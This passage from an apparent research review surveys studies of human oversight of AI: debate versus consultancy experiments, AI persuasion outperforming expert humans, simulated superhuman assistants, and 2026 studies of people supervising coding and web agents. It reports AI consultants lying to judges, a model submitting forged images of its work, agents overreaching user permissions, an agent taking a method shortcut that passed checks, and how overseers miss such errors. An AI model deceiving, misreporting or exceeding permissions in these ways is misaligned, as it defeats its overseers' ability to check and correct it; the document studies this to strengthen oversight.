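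The researchers also introduced the conditions at different times, starting with debates in February 2023, then adding consultancy in June and AI debaters in July. By then some participants had left and others had joined. Debate still did better in an analysis that allowed for differences between judges (*p* = 0.049). But the analysis could not correct for the months participants had spent learning to judge debates before consultancy began.

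### The forecast

Michael and colleagues then examined the human sessions in which judges had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of those 24 debates (46%), the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 13 of those 25 consultancies (52%), the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

A dishonest consultant could say that nothing in the story supported the other answer, with nobody there to contradict him. Judges learned to ask for quotations from particular parts of the story, even parts chosen at random, and to make the consultant explain them. This sometimes worked, but the judges had not read the story, so they did not know which parts to ask for.

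The forecast follows from these errors because a more skilled honest debater would find the evidence that the students missed, whereas a more skilled dishonest consultant would be better at hiding it. Results with GPT-4, a less skilled debater than the students, seemed to fit this pattern. Judges were more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy when the students argued than when GPT-4 did, though neither difference was statistically significant.

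GPT-4 differed from the students in more than general skill. Judges were right 87% of the time when it was a dishonest consultant and only 74% when it was an honest one. It lied so badly that it gave itself away, perhaps because its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest. About a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

The forecast for debate also assumes that the honest debater gains more than the dishonest one as both become more skilled. Otherwise, accuracy won't rise. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a better liar might find a strategy their students had missed. They did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but disputes about physics are seldom as easy to settle as disputes about a short story, where a quotation is often enough.

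### AI debaters on the same kind of story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison using AI debaters. The study again used QuALITY stories that the judge could not read, and software again marked which quotations were genuine. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each speech, and the researchers used a model to select the most persuasive.

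Twenty-one trained judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They chose the right answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate test, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Debate between AI debaters therefore had the same ten-point advantage over consultancy that Michael and colleagues had found with students. A few months earlier, debate had shown no advantage with GPT-4.

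The errors also had similar causes. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the debaters' skill affected judges' accuracy. Human judges were less accurate when they read debates between weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than when the debaters were GPT-4 Turbo. In a larger experiment with an AI judge, accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. This is good evidence for the part of the forecast about debate, at least for debates about stories that the debaters can quote.

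The evidence that skill makes consultancy worse comes mainly from AI judges, whose accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael noted that the AI judge agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. If half the consultants lie, such a judge will be right only about half the time. Human judges were more sceptical, and their accuracy with GPT-4 Turbo as consultant was 78%. This was barely lower than the 80% that Michael and colleagues had recorded with GPT-4, using different judges and questions.

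### Why earlier debates had not helped

Before the student debates, two experiments with QuALITY questions had found that written arguments did not improve judges' accuracy. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges one argument for each answer. Passages that people had selected from the story did improve accuracy. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish and colleagues, 2022), added a counter-argument to each side. Judges who saw selected passages were right 74.8% of the time without the arguments and 72.2% with both rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

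Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why their debates had worked better. Their debates could always go on for another round, which discouraged lying, and their judges could ask questions. Their judges also could not read the story, whereas Parrish's could look through it for a limited time.

The results from Khan and colleagues make the hidden story the most likely reason. Their debates always lasted three rounds, and human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript, so neither open-ended debate nor questions from the judge were necessary.

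One of Parrish's examples shows why access to the story matters. The question was what mainly concerned an alien ship. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, and the other side replied that the story never mentions any bounty hunters. A judge with the text can check this herself, but one without it has to rely on the debaters. If the dishonest debater cannot quote a passage that mentions bounty hunters, she has some evidence that the story contains none.

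Quotations may help judges more than arguments do. In a study by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and it did worst with arguments alone. This resembles Parrish's result with people, who benefited from the selected passages but not from the arguments.

### Debates with nothing to quote

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and questions without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about. The five experiments had 507 participants in total. Each person chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate of three short rounds or questioned a consultant, and,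 in most experiments, chose again. The researchers asked them not to look anything up.

In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The honest debater cited Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and the dishonest one replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". A reader who had never heard of Concorde could rely only on the debaters' claims to decide who was right. Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the facts in which the wrong answer was correct.

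Debate helped people identify the true statement. Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 switching to the true statement and four switching away from it. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than after debate.

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate, because the debate group's accuracy happened to start well below 50%, which left more room to improve. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 participants rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, or about ten points.

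Debate's advantage over consultancy is also uncertain. People were nine points more accurate after the main debate than after consultancy, but in groups of this size that difference could easily be due to chance. The debate group also improved more than the consultancy group, by a margin that is larger and harder to attribute to chance, but this is partly because the debate group was less accurate at the start.

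### Comparing the forecast with the results

| Debaters | Evidence the judge could trust | Before or without help | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and researchers | Quotations | about 50% | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Quotations | about 50% | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 58% | 49% |

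The most capable model, in the last row, produced the lowest accuracy in both columns, but the task and the judges also differed. Carro's judges had no quotations to rely on and each judged a single debate, while Khan's had passed a selection test and had weeks of practice. The row therefore does not clearly refute the forecast for debate or confirm it for consultancy. Carro's judges were also about as accurate after consultancy as before it, so the consultant did not help them but did not clearly mislead them either.

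Comparisons within each study are more useful. Debate produced higher accuracy than consultancy with the students and with GPT-4 Turbo, and the results with Claude Opus 4.5 suggest the same. So Michael and colleagues were right to expect that the advantage they saw with people would appear with AI once it could argue well. Their forecast that debate improves with skill also held in the one study that varied skill on the same kind of question. Results with AI judges support their forecast that consultancy gets worse with skill, but no direct comparison with human judges does yet.

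The kinds of knowledge gap tested limit how far these results generalize. In the story experiments, the debaters knew more than the judge only because they had read a text she had not. Claude Opus 4.5 had more scientific knowledge than Carro's participants, which is closer to how a future AI system would differ from its overseer, but the questions were still simple factual ones. None of these experiments tested judges on arguments that were too difficult for them to follow.

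The results also depend on having a human judge, at least when there is no hidden text. In Carro's experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Elasky and colleagues used AI judges on programming and logic problems and found that an AI critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Developers who want to replace human judges with cheaper AI ones therefore cannot assume that the results from human judges will still apply.

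A direct test of the forecast would keep the stories, quotations and human judges the same and change only the debaters, using GPT-4, students and a current model in turn. Judges' accuracy in debates has little room to improve on these stories. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would reach only about 92.5%, because some questions are ambiguous, and Khan's judges already reached 88%. The test would be more informative about consultancy. If the forecast is right, judges will accept the wrong answer from well over 40% of dishonest consultants.

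## Simulating an assistant better than any hidden expert

The central limit of using people to play future AI is that they can have more information or time than the overseer, but not more skill than humans have. The student debaters knew more than their judges only because they had read a story hidden from the judges, and nothing the experimenters could have given them would have made them argue better than the best human debater.

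### Where a hidden expert is still better

The limit matters more for some kinds of work than for others. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects to a professional standard. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, it consists of 240 real projects from the site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Reviewers compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026.

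In July 2026, a hidden freelancer could therefore still have done better than the best model on about 84% of these projects. That share has probably fallen as newer models have come out. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

But the freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project, so they could not reply while a participant waited. Participants could instead send a brief and review the result days later, as clients do. This would show how people check excellent work, but not how they check it when a new piece arrives every few minutes.

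In forecasting, a hidden expert would be about as good as the software she was imitating. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.935), although four of them individually beat every bot. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records.

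For other tasks, no person could play the assistant. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's new models took 30 hours during testing to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer could check every step. A wizard could not do that in a week, let alone while a participant waited.

### How far a human understates a persuasive AI

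An overseer who cannot check an answer may accept it because the assistant argues well, so it matters whether a hidden person can argue as well as an AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money for being persuasive. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Those who chatted knew that the persuader might be a human or an AI, and might not be helpful.

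| Persuader | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Deceptive arguments from paid humans lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, and Claude's lowered it by 15.1. If researchers had used the humans as hidden stand-ins for Claude, they would have measured about half the drop that Claude caused.

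They would also have missed how people's reactions changed. Claude's advantage in getting people to choose its answer began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, while the humans' influence stayed the same. When quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments for the wrong one, they followed Claude less afterwards (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%). A similar experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. A study using a hidden human might therefore understate an AI's influence at first and overstate it later in a long enough session.

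The result varied by model. DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall, but it was significantly more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because Liu and colleagues reused the humans from the first experiment.

The humans were also ordinary online workers who wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Better persuaders might have matched Claude. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this with far more skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants discussed British policy by text without knowing whether they were talking to a person or a model, and rated their agreement with a proposal before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation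 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them | Their effect as a share of AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 | 36% |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 56% |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 54% |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 64% |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 70% |

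Even a world-class debater would have been a poor stand-in for these models. As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was not statistically significant. Professional canvassers trying to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

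Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) reached a different conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. They combined 12 comparisons from seven earlier studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. However, their search ended in May 2025, and seven of the comparisons tested older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on single messages, which people have time to polish. A hidden human may have been an adequate substitute for those models but may be a poor one for a current model in live conversation.

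Hackenburg and colleagues also limited the AI to about the reply length and speed of elite debaters, who averaged 54 words and 95 seconds per reply. Without the limit, the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the limit, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across conditions, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate claims.

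The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Either way, the debaters seem to have been limited more by how much they could produce than by their skill in choosing arguments. That's encouraging for hidden-human studies, because researchers can increase a wizard's output.

### Giving the wizard answers, time and colleagues

At the debaters' pace, a 294-word reply would take nearly nine minutes. A wizard who had written her arguments in advance could send a reply that long in seconds, but the experiment did not allow pasting. By preparing replies, a wizard can imitate an assistant's speed if the researchers know what participants will ask. An unexpected objection would slow her down, which may also reveal that she is human.

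Several wizards can share the work. Six debaters who each wrote a sixth of the reply could finish in about a minute and a half, if they avoided repeating or contradicting one another. A team with a lawyer, a doctor and an engineer could also imitate an assistant's breadth. But a larger team is not necessarily more skilled. In Wilson's forecasting results, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question, far more than the ten best bots did.

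A team of hidden experts also cannot imitate copies of one assistant, which cross-examination in debate requires. Copies matter in ordinary supervision too, because an overseer who discovers that one copy misreads dates should suspect all of them, whereas one expert's mistake is weak evidence about the others.

To simulate better judgement, researchers can give the wizard the answers. The student debaters had a mild version of this advantage, and forecasting allows a much larger one. Suppose researchers choose 100 yes-or-no questions about obscure events that happened last month, and participants do not know the outcomes. On 90 questions the wizard gives a 90% chance to what happened, and on the other ten she gives a 90% chance to what did not. The simulated forecaster is right nine times out of ten when it is 90% sure, so its confidence is justified. Its Brier score, the average squared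 difference between forecast and outcome, is

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. If the best human and AI forecasters scored 0.15 on the same questions, participants would be supervising a forecaster better than any that exists.

The simulation would start to fail when a participant asked for reasons. The wizard knows what happened but may not know how anyone could have predicted it, so she has to make up an explanation in hindsight. With an answer key, she can therefore imitate an assistant's accuracy but not its understanding. Researchers can use this simulation to study whether people accept bare recommendations, but not whether a good explanation helps them catch mistakes.

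### Language models as wizards

A language model can supply the speed and breadth that a person lacks. In *On LLM Wizards*, GPT-4 played an assistant that tried to persuade people to adopt electric cars, electrify their homes or give to charity. Before letting it talk to people, the researchers tested it in 131 conversations with copies of GPT-4 playing the participants. Automated checks found hardly any toxic messages, but the messages became more alike as the conversations went on, and some conversations drifted off course.

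Rehearsals of this kind are a cheap way to find faults in the wizard, but they cannot show how people will react. One copy of GPT-4 may keep answering a repetitive message that would make a person leave.

Unlike a person, a model can also be copied. Its skill is limited to that of current models, but they are already more persuasive in text than the best people tested. Researchers studying how an overseer copes with a very persuasive assistant should therefore use a model as the wizard, even if a debating champion is available.

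A hybrid wizard is a person who works with a model. In *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz*, Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro (2026) built an assistant called SocraBot on GPT-4o. It followed designers' speech and screens while they designed an engine bracket, and offered questions and suggestions. In live sessions, the wizard was a researcher who reviewed SocraBot's messages and sent the ones she approved. The model often misunderstood what the designer was doing, so the team made interpreting the designer's actions and writing the message separate steps, and let the wizard correct the interpretation.

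Hybrid wizards can imitate an assistant that has a current model's breadth but makes fewer mistakes. If a model makes ten mistakes in 100 messages and the wizard corrects eight, the participant sees an assistant that is right 98% of the time. The wizard missed the other two mistakes despite looking for them, so they may resemble a future assistant's mistakes more closely than the eight obvious ones do.

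However, the wizard's review slows replies, and by rejecting messages she does part of the overseer's job. To learn how people would supervise the model without her, researchers need to save the messages she rejected and show them to other participants.

### Choosing a less capable overseer

Researchers can also choose overseers who know less, instead of making the assistant seem better. Ajeya Cotra proposed this approach in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She called it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the overseers' and the experts'. The overseers try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge how well the overseers did.

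*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) tested a simple version. Participants without specialist knowledge answered difficult multiple-choice exam questions while chatting with a language model that was often wrong. People alone got about 57% right and the model alone about 66%, but together they got about 75%. Experts would have reached about 90%. The pairs also did better than either alone on questions about stories that participants did not have time to read properly.

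These figures allow a rough estimate of how well people used the model. If the person's mistakes and the model's were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right about 85% of the time (1 − 0.43 × 0.34). An overseer who could always tell which one was right would therefore have scored about 19 points above the model's 66%. Participants achieved about half of that gain. This overstates how well they judged which answer was right if talking to the model also helped them find answers that neither had at first.

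Sandwiching requires no deception, and it gives overseers a real assistant, with its speed, breadth and fluently worded mistakes. But the experts have to understand the answers well enough to grade them, so it cannot test oversight of work that nobody understands. Bowman's assistant also was not trying to mislead anyone, whereas a deceptive AI system could put its mistakes where it predicted the overseer would not look.

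A more demanding version could use the freelance projects. 新智元 describes a 3D modelling job in which GPT-5.5 submitted forged images of its work, and reviewers could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. AI systems that replaced the human reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. Researchers could give the same files to ordinary clients, ask them to accept or reject the work, and compare their decisions with those of the expert reviewers. This would measure how much clients over-rely on a real agent that makes its own mistakes, in work they could not have done themselves.

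### Chess with advisers who may lie

Chess ratings predict players' results, so researchers can measure how much more capable an adviser is than an overseer, which they can only estimate in most fields. *Lying to chess players for alignment*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed games in which a weak player faces a stronger opponent with the help of several expert advisers. Some advisers want the player to win and others want the player to lose, but the player does not know which are which. Forum members then played a few informal games.

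Under the usual rating formula, a player's expected score against an opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where *d* is the opponent's rating minus the player's. Suppose someone rated 1200 plays an opponent rated 1600. Alone, she can expect to score 9%. If she averages 36% with advice, she is playing like someone rated 1500, so the advice is worth 300 points to her even though some of it is dishonest. If she could have copied the moves of an honest adviser rated 2000, she would have scored 91%. Being unable to tell whom to believe has therefore cost her 500 points.

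A few games cannot provide such an estimate. Even after 30 games, the margin of error on the 36% would be about 17 percentage points. The informal games are more useful for collecting examples of how advisers lie and what makes a player believe them.

Chess programs have long been far stronger than any person, so a hidden adviser could also give superhuman advice by consulting one and putting its moves into words. Sometimes the adviser herself could not fully explain the reasons for a move. This imitates unfamiliar concepts better than an answer key does, because the player can think of any reply to the program's plan and see how the program would respond.

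Chess cannot simulate an assistant's breadth. Both sides in chess also agree on what counts as winning, whereas an assistant planning a hospital's budget could mislead its overseer about which results matter.

### Planting errors in real work

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes drills that take place during an organisation's ordinary work. The organisation plants errors in an AI system's advice, much as researchers did with ChatGPT's advice to doctors. Apart from those errors, staff use the real assistant, with its normal speed, range and style, under their usual workload and deadlines. These conditions are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

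Someone has to intercept each planted error before it does harm. In a hospital, the drill should end when the doctor accepts the wrong dose, before a nurse prepares it. Drills also need to be frequent enough to estimate how often staff miss errors. If staff miss 20 of 40 planted errors, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. At one drill a month, even that estimate would take more than three years.

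A planted error is usually one that a person could think of, so drills alone do not simulate an assistant better than any human expert. The assistant may also abandon the error as soon as someone asks about it, because the model did not make the mistake and may recognise it. The organisation could make the test harder by instructing the model to defend the error. Results in Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this added persuasion could make a large difference. Participants in that study were hardly better at sensing dishonesty when more of a persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

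### Answers that nobody can follow

In *HCI for AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris (2025), who directs research on human-AI interaction at Google DeepMind, sets out an agenda for studying systems that match or exceed people at most mental work. She proposes that researchers in human-computer interaction develop new interfaces, design and evaluation methods, benchmarks and ways of collecting data. In the description of a talk at Princeton, she asks how designers can prototype experiences "at the limits of our current imaginations" and how interfaces should handle systems that may deceive their users. She also asks how people can bridge the "gulf of evaluation" when a system reaches its answer in a way unlike human thinking or too complex for the user to grasp.

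Experimenters can already study deception, because they can tell both people and models to lie. The gulf of evaluation is harder to simulate. A wizard can use jargon that the participant does not know, but another expert could explain it. If an assistant used a concept that no person had, no expert could explain it, and the experimenters might not know whether the answer was right.

Researchers could run such an experiment with computer-checked mathematics. They could take a long proof written by an AI system, change one step so that the checking program rejects it, and ask mathematicians to judge both versions using the AI's explanation but not the program. Because the program would determine which version was sound, the researchers wouldn't need to understand the proof. The mathematicians' verdicts would show how well people can supervise reasoning that no one has mastered, at least in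 fields where software can check the answers, which it can't do for a plan to run a company.

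## How people supervise AI agents in 2026

By 2026, AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out by editing files, running commands or using websites, were in everyday use, and researchers could observe how people supervised them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, about 40 times as long as each Volvo driver spent supervising the car. Researchers can now check the simulations' findings against interviews, experiments and Anthropic's usage data.

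### Reading the plan instead of the code

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Most used agents every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewer asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, without defining oversight.

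The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into small pieces. They occasionally watched it work, and they reviewed what it produced. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it ran. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the agent finished each small piece quickly, so developers could inspect the result instead.

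Reviewing the result was also a lot of work, because developers had not written the code and had to read it again after every correction. They used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. "I don't care what it does in between," one said.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's summaries and its stated reasons for signs of trouble.
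- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

Each shortcut can save more time than it risks, but they can all fail together. If an agent misunderstands the question, as the AI that miscounted the November returns did, it can repeat the mistake in the plan, the code and the tests, so the tests will pass.

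These accounts come from interviews, and nobody compared them with logs, but other developers gave similar accounts a year later. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), interviewees said they adjusted their oversight to the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. Several said they skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much.

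### Permission requests by the dozen

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers had to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. They approved 97% of the requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. The higher rejection rate for plans fits the interviews, in which developers said they put much of their effort into planning. But a plan usually contains more to disagree with than a single command, so the difference doesn't prove that developers read plans more carefully.

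A 97% approval rate doesn't show over-reliance by itself, because people should approve about 98% of requests if 98% are harmless. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, which gives an over-reliance rate of 86.4%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

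Developers might be more careful with their own code than these testers were in an environment set up for the study. Anthropic was also making a case for its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Many people had already stopped answering permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with them switched off. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes switching them off as one way users escape "approval fatigue". An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among the most experienced users, the share was above 40%, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many experienced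 users were therefore still supervising the agent, but had moved from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong, which works only if they can see the problem in time.

Anthropic's automatic check, now the default for most individual and team subscribers, also reduces the number of permission requests. People might examine each request more closely if they saw fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with a scripted assistant and 113 people from outside the software industry. The assistant took 18 actions in a simulated day of emails and travel, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

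| Who decided | Requests per person | Overreaching actions approved when shown |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model first, then the person for doubtful actions | 10.0 | 46% |
| The person, through rules set in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

Receiving fewer requests did not make people stricter. Participants in the group that set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw. That figure is not directly comparable with the others, because people who had chosen "never" did not see those requests. Even counting automatic refusals, though, this group blocked only 40% of overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything.

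Some of these approvals were reasonable. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, the group's approval rate for overreaching actions falls from 40% to 32%.

### When people stop checking

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some had deliberately stopped checking unimportant work. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped, for example when an AI cited an article that did not exist. One interviewee said that once the AI was doing a good job, "then I become mindless".

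The researchers then had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a "silent" defect that the check did not detect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

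| Stage | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The code contained a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant did more than run the required check | 65 |
| The participant checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| This produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. They missed or failed to fix the other 43 (61%), and in 34 of those cases rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

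Most of these participants still did some checking, but without looking for anything in particular. For instance, they asked the agent to "check" its own code. Counts of tests and messages would have made many of them look like careful overseers. Time spent was a better sign, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

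A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is uncertain how quickly the effect faded. Feedback may have had a longer effect. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were more often relevant. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

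### A correct answer from one fly

Developers can at least test whether a program works. In science, the method matters even when the answer is right. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. They distinguish three oversight practices:

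- post-hoc auditing, which means reconstructing what an agent did after it has finished
- real-time monitoring, which means watching for problems and stepping in during the work
- steering, which means setting the agent's task, limits and permissions before it starts

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly was typical, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the laboratory initially marked it correct. Only an audit of the agent's steps revealed the shortcut.

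The usual measure of over-reliance would miss this mistake because the output was right. But the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with the next group of flies. To include such cases, an experimenter would have to plant faulty methods as well as faulty answers.

For another task, classifying leg movements, the lead researcher used a simple graph. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on the graph should too. The graph lets people spot some errors quickly without reading everything the agent does, but it can look right even when the labels are wrong. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame.

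A full audit can take far longer than reading the answer. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in user studies that people struggled to check an agent's work from a record of its actions. A new interface helped them find errors faster.

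### Preventing errors or catching them

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate websites, with 48 participants in a live web environment. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they did not improve people's ability to stop such actions nearly as much.

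Suppose an agent takes 20 harmful actions without a plan and 10 with one, and its overseer stops half of them either way. With the plan, 5 harmful actions get through instead of 10, but the overseer is no better at catching them. A company that looked only at the harm done might conclude that its staff had become more vigilant, and then be surprised when the agent made a mistake the plan could not prevent.

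Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings suggest that people needed not only a stop button but also to recognise when a risky moment called for their judgement. Hidden-human studies can help investigate this, because the hidden human can produce a risky moment on cue. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues had a researcher play a web agent for 20 participants. Some runs went normally and others included errors or risky actions. They aimed to learn what people want from such agents, but the same set-up could measure how often people intervene.

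### Answers the model is unsure about

People who cannot check everything could concentrate on cases where the AI has little confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions on which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They answered 38.3% of questions correctly with this help, compared with 28.4% without it.

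Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.213). Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. They also noticed that participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when it was correct.

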